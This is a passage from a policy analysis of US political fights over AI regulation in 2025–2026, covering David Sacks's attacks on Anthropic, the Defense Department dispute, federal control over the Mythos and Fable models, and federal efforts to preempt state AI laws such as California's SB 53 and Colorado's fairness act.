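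Sacks objected that fifty states might each set up their own reporting system, which would be "a trap for startups". He also called SB 53 "the camel's nose under the tent", because its author, Scott Wiener, and his allies had 17 more AI bills waiting. He said Colorado showed where this was going.

Sacks then turned to Colorado's fairness rule, SB 24-205. He gave the example of a loan officer who considers only credit ratings and savings but still approves one group less often than another. He said the developer of the officer's AI model could be liable even if the model's answer was true. MeriTalk quoted him as concluding that developers could comply only by adding "a new DEI layer", so that "we're back to woke AI again".

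So by the "woke" law he mainly meant Colorado's, and he saw SB 53 as a step toward more laws like it. On October 24 he added California's civil rights agency and Illinois to the list, and called bans on algorithmic discrimination "a backdoor way of requiring DEI models", according to Speak AI's *NBA Gambling Scandal, Tesla Trillion Dollar Vote, Billionaire Tax, Amazon Robots*. He also said that Colorado had in effect prohibited any negative model output about a protected group. That was wrong, because the act covered decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, not opinions in chatbot output.

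Colorado passed its fairness law 16 months before California passed SB 53, so the dates don't support the idea that frontier rules lead to fairness rules. Lawyers at Covington, writing on Inside Global Tech in 2024, pointed out that Colorado's bill regulated systems by their use in important decisions, while the frontier bill SB 1047 regulated them by their technical capabilities. A company could comply with SB 53 without comparing how its model treats different groups.

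Sacks's case is stronger on preemption. In 2025 Anthropic opposed a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which would have blocked Colorado's fairness rule along with California's frontier rule. By helping to defeat it, Anthropic also preserved laws that Sacks considered woke. But this was a side effect, and he offered no evidence that Anthropic intended it. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, so the same reasoning would also count against nearly every Republican senator.

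He also made an argument against both kinds of rule that does not depend on one leading to the other. He said that discrimination is already illegal, as is a cyberattack carried out with AI, so the states were going after the tool instead of the person who misuses it. This is a coherent reason to oppose both kinds of rule, but it is an objection to regulating developers, not to "woke" values. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, because prosecuting someone after a mass killing does not undo it, and a model might cause harm without anyone intending to misuse it.

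Sacks openly explained why the word "woke" mattered to Republicans. He said many had refused to support the moratorium because they were angry at big technology companies for censoring conservatives and did not want to help them. He expected more to "come on board" once they realized what blue states were doing. Those Republicans might have been persuaded by a warning that Democrats were putting DEI into AI models, though probably not by one about startups' paperwork.

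He repeated this argument in December. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, he said that "ideological meddling" of the kind found in state discrimination laws had produced "black George Washington". He was referring to pictures made by Google's Gemini, which no state law had required. Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'* reported that he accused blue states, on Fox, of trying to "insert their woke ideology in AI models".

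### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on October 21 with a statement that did not name Sacks. He said Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan, had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, and was offering Claude to federal agencies for $1. He wrote that he preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that Anthropic had supported SB 53 in the meantime because Congress was too slow.

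Anthropic supported SB 53 and had given lukewarm support to SB 1047. Both were frontier safety bills, and neither required companies to test for discrimination. In his posts, Sacks named no fairness rule that Anthropic had backed, so the claim that it had an "agenda" for woke AI has little support.

Sacks's own figures are evidence against his claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the "frenzy" of state AI legislation. He said on the podcast that all 50 states had introduced AI bills in 2025, more than a thousand in total, and that 118 AI laws had passed. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that one company was behind this. Anthropic's political operation was growing, and its lobbying spending almost tripled to $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, but OpenAI had spent more than that in the previous year.

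Amodei wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million and applies "only to the very largest". That is true of the law's main requirements, but smaller frontier developers still have to meet a few. If all 50 states copied SB 53, Anthropic and its large rivals would have to file 50 sets of reports, while most startups would have no duties because they never train a frontier model.

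Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. The exemption helps Anthropic's smaller competitors and leaves Anthropic covered, since its revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, though a critic could cite the proposal as proof that the company helped write its own regulation. Amodei added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, which gives it a commercial reason not to harm them.

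Musk had long called Claude "woke AI", and Amodei cited two studies to defend it against the charge of political bias. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than most major rivals' models. In a Stanford study, users had rated many models from other companies as more biased than Anthropic's. Amodei conceded that no model is balanced in every reply. He was choosing evidence that supported his own product, though a conservative think tank had no obvious reason to favor Claude.

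A few days later, Sacks and his cohosts discussed a study with a less favorable result. According to a summary in Spoken Goods' *NBA Gambling Scandal, Tesla Trillion Dollar Vote, Billionaire Tax, Amazon Robots* (2025), the study found that versions of GPT and Claude valued white people and Western nations less than others, and that xAI's Grok 4 Fast was the least biased. Sacks said he wanted to know more about the method before relying on the findings.

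These studies are compatible because they measured different things. A model can give balanced answers about taxes or abortion and still favor one group over another when a researcher forces it to choose. None of the results shows that Claude is more biased than GPT. They also aren't evidence about Anthropic's lobbying, since a company's position on fairness rules need not match its chatbot's political leaning.

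Both sides had something to gain. 404 Media observed that talk of powerful and frightening AI makes the companies that build it seem more valuable, and may bring regulation that favors them as incumbents. It also thought the accusation would be more convincing from someone other than Sacks or Musk, who had their own investments or companies as well as influence over the government. Sacks denied targeting Anthropic. He noted that the White House had approved Claude for government use, and said the company had presented itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

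### The Defense Department dispute

Anthropic had given Trump's officials personal and partisan reasons to dislike it. Amodei had urged friends to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024 and had called Trump "a feudal warlord". The company then hired several of Biden's AI officials, including the former head of the AI Safety Institute. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these choices with the donations and flattery that other technology executives offered the president.

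In early 2026 Anthropic refused a Defense Department contract because the contract did not explicitly prohibit using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department responded by naming the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Trump called the company's people "leftwing nut jobs" and accused them of trying to "strong-arm" the department. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex". In April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that Amodei was "an ideological lunatic".

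The government had a serious argument behind its insults, since an elected government has good reason not to let a supplier decide which lawful operations its military may carry out. Anthropic could reply that a supplier may choose what it sells, and that the government could buy from someone else. But that dispute does not explain why the department declared the company a risk rather than only declining the contract.

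OpenAI accepted terms allowing the military to use its models for "any lawful purpose". Its contract also noted that current law or policy did not allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. xAI agreed to similar terms, and so did Google in late April, which angered some Google employees, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

In a message to staff that leaked in March, Amodei said the administration was hostile because Anthropic had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", had supported regulation, and had kept to its limits on military use. He later apologized for the message's tone. Kahn thought this explanation was probably correct, though it is also the one most flattering to the company.

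The dispute was over Anthropic's attempt to restrict one customer by contract, not over a fairness rule or a frontier safety rule. Trump and Hegseth nevertheless described Anthropic's position as left-wing ideology, much as Sacks had described its support for state laws.

### Government control over Mythos and Fable

While the Defense Department was treating Anthropic as a risk, other officials wanted its latest model, Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic had given access only to selected organizations. Staff at the National Security Agency were testing the model, and the White House was preparing guidance that would let more agencies use it despite the designation.

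In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give any more organizations access to Mythos. Transformer, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House was concerned that the model might fall into the wrong hands and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve new customers as well as the government. No statute gave the White House authority over the release. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

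Shakeel Hashim, who wrote Transformer's account, agreed that a private company should not decide alone how to release such capabilities, but objected that the government had no defined threshold for intervening and was relying on the company's fear of making a bad relationship worse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was warning that somebody could use AI and biological data to create something "10 times worse than Covid". Sacks had called similar warnings from Anthropic fear-mongering.

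In early June, Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for government review 30 days before release. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for general use. The next day, Amodei wrote that frontier models "should face mandatory third-party testing for cyber, bio, and autonomy risks", and that this testing should include the power to block a model that posed a catastrophic risk.

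Two days later, the administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company responded by suspending both models for everyone. It said the directive gave no details of the threat, but that officials apparently knew of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. *Trump Says He No Longer Views Anthropic as National Security Threat* (Burg, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that a competitor, which he did not name, had "turned Anthropic in".

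Anthropic argued that the jailbreak exposed only some of Mythos's abilities, and more than 100 independent security experts signed a letter calling for an end to the restrictions. They wrote that other models already had the exposed abilities and that defenders needed tools to find flaws. Amodei had earlier refused a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Bessent told him the refusal was "a bad decision". One official replied to the company that "You can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out of it.

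Some of the criticism was purely partisan. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, to assess the jailbreak research. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, pointed out that she listed her pronouns on X and wore a hat supporting Democrats in her profile picture, neither of which had anything to do with whether her assessment was right.

On June 19, after meeting Amodei at the G7 summit, Trump told Axios that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly". When asked whether he still saw the company and its chief executive as a national security threat, he said, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe". The government relaxed the controls on Mythos on June 26. It lifted those on Fable four days later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

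Trump said he changed his mind because the company had responded quickly to his administration. Amodei had not withdrawn his support for mandatory testing or SB 53, so Trump evidently did not see those positions as a threat in themselves.

### The "DMV for AI"

The accusation of regulatory capture returned that summer in a dispute over open-weight models. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the government to leave such models unrestricted, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei, responding to accusations that the company wanted to protect its closed models from competition, said he had "never advocated" a ban.

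In August the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser but still sat on government advisory committees, pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly denied it. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the argument that followed.

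Sacks compared the regulator he thought Amodei wanted to a department of motor vehicles, the state office where Americans wait in line for a driver's license. He wrote that models would have to wait for testing and approval while Chinese developers went ahead without such constraints. In his summary of the disagreement, Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

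This criticism was fairer than the one he had made in October 2025. A testing body that can block a model is close to a licensing authority, whereas SB 53 requires no approval before release. An established company knows how to pass the tests and can afford a delay, while a new competitor might run out of money waiting. The charge of regulatory capture fit OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal for the same reason.

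Amodei replied that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed the leading developers and helped smaller ones, through exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's capabilities. Such exemptions would protect most startups, but not a fast-growing rival once it built a frontier model and needed permission to release it.

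Kahn thought Sacks had exaggerated the danger to competition. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, even if large chains find those rules easier to follow. The comparison is limited because starting a frontier AI company costs billions of dollars and the market already has few companies, but it does show that mandatory safety standards need not produce a monopoly.

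Sacks's complaint about queues also applied to the administration's own recent directive, which had kept Fable unavailable for more than two weeks and, by Anthropic's account, did not explain the threat. A statutory regulator would at least have to publish its tests, so developers would know in advance how to pass them.

### Policy or company?

If Sacks and his colleagues chose whom to label based on policy, they should have criticized anyone who supported similar rules, and they sometimes did. In 2023, before he entered government, Sacks warned that the leading AI labs in general would seek rules only they could follow. On an August 2026 episode of *All-In*, he argued that proposed regulatory frameworks would help incumbents and hurt innovation, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026).

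The White House also pressed Utah's legislature to drop a Republican-led bill on child safety and AI transparency, as MacKenzie reported in *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill* for an advocacy group that supports AI regulation. Compact's *On AI, Trump Should Support Red States* concluded that Sacks's talk of blue states' "woke ideology" was a "canard", because the administration's first major target was a red state. The administration evidently objected to state regulation for reasons beyond wokeness.

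But other companies took positions like Anthropic's without receiving the same treatment:

| Company | Position on frontier safety rules | Terms for military use | Treatment by the administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Backed SB 53; later called for mandatory testing | Refused | Public insults, "supply chain risk" designation, export controls |
| OpenAI | Proposed federal licensing in 2023; opposed SB 1047 and SB 53; asked for a stronger SB 53 in 2026 | Accepted | Request to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6 |
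| Google | Opposed SB 1047 | Accepted | No comparable public attacks by mid-2026 |
| xAI | Musk backed SB 1047 | Accepted | Justice Department support against Colorado's fairness rule |

Musk's case is the clearest evidence that policy did not decide who was attacked. He had signed the 2023 pause letter and backed SB 1047, which was much stricter than SB 53, yet he supported Sacks against Anthropic. OpenAI had also warned that AI could cause human extinction and called for AI licensing, but its president, Greg Brockman, had become the largest donor to Trump's main super PAC.

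On the day the government relaxed the restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration was thus willing to restrain a friendly company's model for security reasons, but it did not call the company's leaders lunatics when it did so.

Part of the apparent contradiction comes from a real disagreement about who should have control. Anthropic wanted laws with published thresholds that would bind every large developer and outlast one president. The administration preferred requests and directives that it could make or withdraw at will. An official could therefore support government power over dangerous models and oppose Anthropic's bills without contradiction. That would explain the criticism of SB 53 and the "DMV", but not the abuse of Amodei or the complaint about a security expert's hat.

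On balance, policy explains why Sacks first attacked Anthropic, which had opposed the moratorium and was the only major developer to have backed SB 53. The events of 2026 had more to do with the company's refusal to accept the government's terms and its reputation as an ally of Democrats.

### Evidence from the four tests

Sacks's post of October 20 is the strongest evidence so far that speakers were merging the two labels. Earlier critics had attacked fairness rules and frontier safety rules in the same speech. Sacks instead treated support for a frontier safety rule as a way to bring in fairness rules, and Krishnan linked the whole AI safety movement to the left. By 2026 Trump and Hegseth were attacking Anthropic's politics without mentioning either kind of rule.

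No legal text in this dispute combined the two labels. The military designation arose from contract terms, and the June directive arose from a security flaw. Trump's voluntary review order dealt with frontier models, even though his administration accused Anthropic of fear-mongering about them.

California's SB 53 was still in force in late 2026, despite the White House campaign against Anthropic, the law's main corporate supporter, and Sacks's attempt to discredit SB 53 by linking it to Colorado's AI fairness law. Colorado narrowed its law after negotiations that Arnold & Porter described as taking place under federal pressure.

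There is little evidence on public opinion. After OpenAI signed its military contract, many consumers dropped ChatGPT and downloaded Claude, so official hostility did not generally drive customers away from Anthropic. Those downloads reflect views on surveillance and weapons more than on AI rules, and nobody has broken the downloads down by party.

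## The attempt to override state AI laws

Republicans in Congress began trying to override state AI laws in May 2025, five months before Sacks attacked Anthropic. They first proposed suspending almost all such laws. After that failed, the White House drafted an executive order that criticized both California's frontier safety law and Colorado's fairness law, but the signed version named only Colorado's.

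### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium in that year's budget bill, which the House passed in May. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", except laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The moratorium would have covered frontier safety rules, which regulate AI models, as well as rules for automated decision systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers.

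The moratorium therefore grouped fairness rules with frontier safety rules, but only because it grouped nearly all state AI laws together. It would also have blocked many rules on deepfakes and on chatbots for children. It did not name any state's law or mention ideology or catastrophe. California did not yet have a frontier safety law to block, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and would not sign SB 53 until September.

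In the Senate, Ted Cruz made the ban a condition on federal broadband money so that it would qualify for a budget bill. At the end of June he agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The exemptions would not have protected a law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) calls this defeat the first roadblock in the administration's campaign against state AI laws.

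### Why Republicans voted against it

Of the 53 Republican senators, only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, but fewer of them disliked the idea than the vote suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed and the moratorium had no chance. A smaller group had already defeated it, and they gave several reasons.

Blackburn was concerned about children and artists. She said Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. Tennessee had enacted the ELVIS Act in 2024, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Her concern for artists was more about control over their likenesses than about copyright, but the music industry cares about both.

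Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin argued on states' rights grounds that states should be free to try their own approaches. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, made a similar argument in a letter to congressional leaders.

Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia came closest to an argument about catastrophe. She had voted for the House bill without noticing the moratorium, and then objected that it violated states' rights. She added that lawmakers had "no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years, so restricting the states could be dangerous. Hawley may have shared that worry, since in September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models for federal evaluation. But in June, extinction, bioweapons and discrimination were not main themes of the Republican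 case against the moratorium.

To these Republicans, "state AI laws" meant laws that they or their own states had wanted. That was a problem for anyone who hoped to revive preemption. Sacks emphasized Colorado so much that fall because he needed an example of a state AI law that Republicans would be glad to see overridden.

### The leaked order attacked both kinds of rule

In a Truth Social post on November 18, 2025, Trump complained that overregulation by the states was threatening investment in AI and accused some states of producing "Woke AI". The next day the White House circulated a six-page draft order, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). The newsletter Transformer published the draft, and the post *Rumored Trump EO* reproduces the text.

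The drafters attacked both California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and Colorado's fairness law. They called SB 53 a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. In the next sentence, they wrote that Colorado's law might force companies to "embed DEI in their programming" and make models "produce false results".

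Up to that point, the draft had criticized the two laws separately, California's for speculation and Colorado's for DEI. The drafters then attributed both to "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", whom they called "responsible for inciting these laws". Five weeks earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The draft did not name the company, but its wording is nearly the same as his. According to Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025), a summary of the draft gave Sacks a role in most of the work assigned to agencies.

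The paragraph combines the two labels more completely than any other official text in this history, but it explains the origins of the two laws poorly. Anthropic supported SB 53, so a critic could at least argue about its motives. Colorado's law came from legislators worried about discrimination, and technology trade groups fought it. Neither fear of catastrophe nor a company seeking an advantage over its rivals explains that law.

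The draft's enforcement plan was equally broad. The attorney general would set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, with no limit on which ones. The Commerce Department would list the laws that conflicted with "the policy set forth in section 1", the section that attacked California and Colorado.

Hendrix noted that the task force resembled an idea from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose cofounder had listed both tech ethics and existential risk as enemies in 2023. The firm had argued that some state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, citing New York's frontier bill as an example. That argument depends on how much a law burdens businesses in other states, so lawyers can use it against laws that require bias audits as well as those that require catastrophe reports.

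### What Trump kept when he signed

Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, after an attempt to put a moratorium in the annual defense bill had also failed. Bullock (2025) compared the two versions of the order in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. He found that the instructions to agencies were almost identical, but that the signed order's statement of purpose was milder and no longer mentioned SB 53, catastrophic risk or regulatory capture.

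Colorado's law was the only one Trump still named. He kept the charge that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" and broadened the complaint about ideology, writing that state laws were "increasingly responsible for requiring entities to embed ideological bias within models". He dropped the word "DEI" and the drafters' title, which had included the word "obstruction". Bullock thinks advocates of preemption prefer the phrase "national framework" because voters like the idea of a federal AI policy much more than the idea of stopping the states.

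Trump also changed the standard for Commerce's list. Officials were now to look for "onerous" laws that conflicted with section 2, a single sentence favoring a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". A law no longer conflicted with the order just because it resembled those attacked in section 1.

The removal of SB 53 from the text did not put it out of reach. Trump kept two minimum criteria for the list:

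- laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs";
- laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution, for example its protection of free speech.

The criterion about outputs fits the administration's view of fairness rules. The one about disclosure fits frontier safety rules, which mostly require publishing and reporting, though it could also cover the notices and impact assessments in a fairness rule. The law firm ZwillGen expected officials to examine both SB 53 and laws that require bias audits, including New York City's. Bullock thought the edit had made it "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain" that the administration would target SB 53.

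Trump also kept an instruction for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC was to do this after Commerce published its list. Such a standard could replace state frontier rules instead of simply removing them, but Trump proposed no federal duty to prevent discrimination by AI in place of Colorado's.

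Nobody in the White House publicly explained the deletions. Bullock pointed out that the July AI Action Plan had taken catastrophic risks seriously, so the scornful language in the draft would have been a change of course. Sacks had said in October that safety reporting to the states "wouldn't be so bad" if that was all the states wanted. Politics probably played a part too, because the administration needed Republican votes for preemption, and Republicans who feared powerful AI were more likely to give up a law against "ideological bias" than a law about disasters.

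Child safety advocates got more from the revision than anyone else. The draft had not mentioned children. In the signed version, Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers or the states' own purchase and use of AI. Bullock noted that these exemptions apply only to the proposal for Congress, not to lawsuits or grants.

### Broadband money and the missing list

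A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order's power depended on lawsuits and money. Trump told Commerce to withhold some federal broadband grants from any state with a law on the list. Bullock considered this the part most likely to influence legislators, since more than $21 billion was potentially at stake. He cited two conservative analysts who had argued during the fight over the moratorium that small conservative states with large rural populations need that money, while California and New York can afford to lose it. The policy would thus have put the most pressure on the small conservative states, even though Sacks promoted it by complaining about blue states.

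Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, tried to influence the list. On February 19, 2026, they wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Colorado's SB 24-205 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (2026). Their letter complained about both Colorado's fairness rule and New York's frontier safety rule.

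The congressmen objected to state regulation as such. They criticized what the letter from the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans called "conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent state regulations" and warned of losing AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party. Each also had reason to bring up his own state's law, so they may have paired the two laws as much because of the states they represented as because they saw a connection between them.

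The list was due on March 11. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that six weeks later Commerce had published neither the list nor the conditions for broadband money. The FCC had 90 days from the list's publication to start work on a disclosure standard. The signed order had avoided saying whether the administration would officially call a frontier safety law "onerous", and the delay left that question open. Meanwhile the White House was phoning Republican state legislators about individual bills, as it had done in Utah. Axios called this approach "whack-a-mole".

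### Two proposals for Congress

The White House published its recommendation, the "National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on March 20, according to Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* (2026). Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. Trump had ordered that it propose preempting state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, except those on the exempt subjects. Those subjects included neither frontier safety nor discrimination, though he had left room to add others. His instructions therefore gave California's frontier law no more protection than Colorado's fairness law.

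A draft of the Great American AI Act followed in early June. It would preempt state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would also extend a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyber threats through fiscal 2035. That law helps defenders, but unlike SB 53, it does not require developers to assess their own models for danger.

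The draft is limited to "development", so SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which bind developers, are the obvious targets. Many fairness rules, such as New York City's bias audit, instead bind the companies that use a model. A court might strike down the duties that Colorado's law places on developers but keep those it places on users. On this reading, the draft would affect frontier safety rules more than fairness rules, although the signed order's attack on Colorado would suggest the reverse.

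News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that by late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

| Text | State laws it targets | Charge against them | Frontier safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May to July 2025 | Nearly all AI laws; none named | None | Covered, though no state had one yet |
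| Leaked order, November 2025 | California's SB 53 and Colorado's SB 24-205 | "Purely speculative" fear, DEI and regulatory capture | Attacked openly; possible federal disclosure standard |
| Signed order, December 2025 | "Onerous" laws; only Colorado's named | "Ideological bias" and "false results" | Not named, but within reach; possible federal disclosure standard |
| Commerce list, due March 2026 | Unpublished in late April | Unpublished in late April | Undecided in late April |
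| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that conflict with the signed order's policy | Conflict with a national standard | Not among the subjects Trump told its authors to exempt |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws related to AI development | State interference with development | Covered for three years |

### The theory that fairness rules compel deception

Trump had also given the FTC a legal theory to develop. Federal law forbids businesses to deceive consumers. If a state makes a company alter a model's truthful output, the theory goes, the state is making the company deceive people, and federal law should prevail. The FTC published its version on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. The argument runs as follows:

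1. AI companies lead people to expect the most accurate answers their systems can give. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the commission's examples included Anthropic's promise that Claude is "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking".
2. People rely on that promise. The FTC cited a figure that more than 90 percent of users do no further fact-checking.
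3. A company deceives them if it secretly steers its model toward some other goal, such as correcting "historical injustices" in the facts.
4. The company's motive makes no difference, so obeying a state law is no defense.
5. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with federal law and gives way to it.

In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' output to advance "the state's ideological objectives".

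Disclosure weakens the argument for preemption. Suppose a company sells a lender a model that predicts who will repay a loan. To avoid liability in Colorado, the company adjusts the scores to bring approval rates for different groups closer together, but it still advertises the most accurate predictions available. The FTC could call that deceptive. If the company instead tells the lender clearly what it has adjusted, it is no longer deceiving the lender and still complies with Colorado's law. The commission accepts this solution, though a line in the terms of service would not be enough. Because companies can obey both laws, Moriarty concludes that the statement makes no serious case for preemption.

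The theory also assumes that the unadjusted output is the true one. The State Attorneys General (2026) replied in their comments that AI models are not inherently unbiased and that removing unlawful bias is "a feature, not a bug". Part of the industry agreed. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, a trade group, said that a facial recognition system needs fine-tuning to work equally well on Black and white faces. A company that does this makes its product both fairer and more accurate, as does the employer who removes an irrelevant penalty from a hiring program.

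The FTC's description would still fit a company that quietly shifted accurate predictions only to equalize results, but Colorado's law does not require that.

### Could the theory reach a frontier safety law?

Under the FTC's reasoning, federal law can preempt a state law only if the state law pushes a company into making hidden changes to its model's answers. This theory would be hard to use against SB 53, because a developer can publish a safety framework, report an incident and protect a whistleblower without changing any answer its model gives.

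A refusal would be the nearest thing to an altered output, because it withholds true information from the user. For example, a developer might test its model and then train it not to explain how to make a pathogen. But Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the FTC said blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no problem. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe their safeguards publicly, which helps give users the kind of notice the FTC wants. Some uncertainty remains because, as PPC Land observed, the FTC did not define where ordinary safety training ends and "ideological steering" begins.

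To attack SB 53, the administration would have to rely on the order's other criterion, compelled disclosure. But the FTC itself wants AI companies to tell users prominently about any goal other than accuracy, and Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) expects companies to object that this also compels speech. Demanding disclosures about ideology would make it harder for the administration to argue that a state may not demand disclosures about catastrophic risk.

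Spencer Fane's lawyers warned that a later administration could use the same theory to override state laws it disliked for opposite political reasons. Moriarty thinks the statement has given future commissions grounds to pursue AI companies over privacy or over advertising hidden in a chatbot's recommendations, even though the order was meant to reduce regulation.

### What the states did in 2026

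Six months after the order, state legislators were increasingly regulating AI, but with narrower bills than before, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. The bills focused on chatbots that talk to children, AI at work and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. In December 2026 the CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, said that state AI regulation was expanding and drawing bipartisan interest.

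Fairness rules and frontier safety rules fared differently. Colorado dropped its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination in May. New York had finished revising its frontier law in March, and Illinois then passed one with stricter audit rules almost unanimously. If legislators saw "AI regulation" as a single partisan cause, Illinois Republicans would have had little reason to vote for the law six months after a Republican president told states to stop regulating AI.

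Federal pressure also fell more heavily on Colorado than on California. The Justice Department set up the order's litigation task force in January, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, and in July the FTC named the same state. California's frontier law had been in force since January, and the leaked draft had treated it as being as objectionable as Colorado's.

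The pressure explains at most part of the difference. Colorado's Democrats had wanted to weaken their law since 2024, mainly because of its cost. The original act also applied to thousands of employers, lenders and landlords, while a frontier law applies to a few large companies that already do most of what it requires. A legislature might well keep the cheaper law even if nobody had called the other one "woke".

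Some states continued to combine fairness and safety rules. Connecticut passed both in one act. In California, Newsom's March 30 executive order told agencies to draft AI safety requirements for companies that do business with the state, and these were to cover bias and civil rights as well as illegal content, according to Cooley's *State AI Laws Where Are They Now* (2026). The order applied to the state's own purchasing, which Trump had told his advisers to leave out of their preemption proposal.

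### How closely the labels merged

The leaked draft is the best evidence that the labels had merged inside the White House. Whoever wrote it blamed a fairness rule and a frontier safety rule on the same people and the same strategy. Evans and Langworthy also opposed both kinds of rule, but their reasons were cost and competition with China. Blackburn, Hawley and Greene, all conservatives, defended the states' right to regulate AI, which is evidence that the opposition did not simply follow party lines.

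The legal texts treat fairness rules and frontier safety rules together, though the administration partly separated them in public. Trump deleted the attack on frontier safety and kept the one on "ideological bias", but he also kept instructions that could be used against both kinds of law. The accusation about ideology became the public argument for a power that extended well beyond fairness rules. Officials who wanted to override the states still needed different legal tools for the two kinds of rule, because the FTC's theory works only against rules that affect outputs, while the June draft would mainly affect rules for developers.

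The different fates of the fairness rules and the frontier safety rules are the clearest evidence that the two labels have not merged, though the frontier laws that survived were mild and cheap to follow. The case offers only indirect evidence about public opinion. A 99-to-1 vote cannot reveal a party divide, and most Republicans who explained their opposition to the moratorium cited concerns about children, musicians and their states' powers.

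## The warnings of September 2026 and the parties' responses

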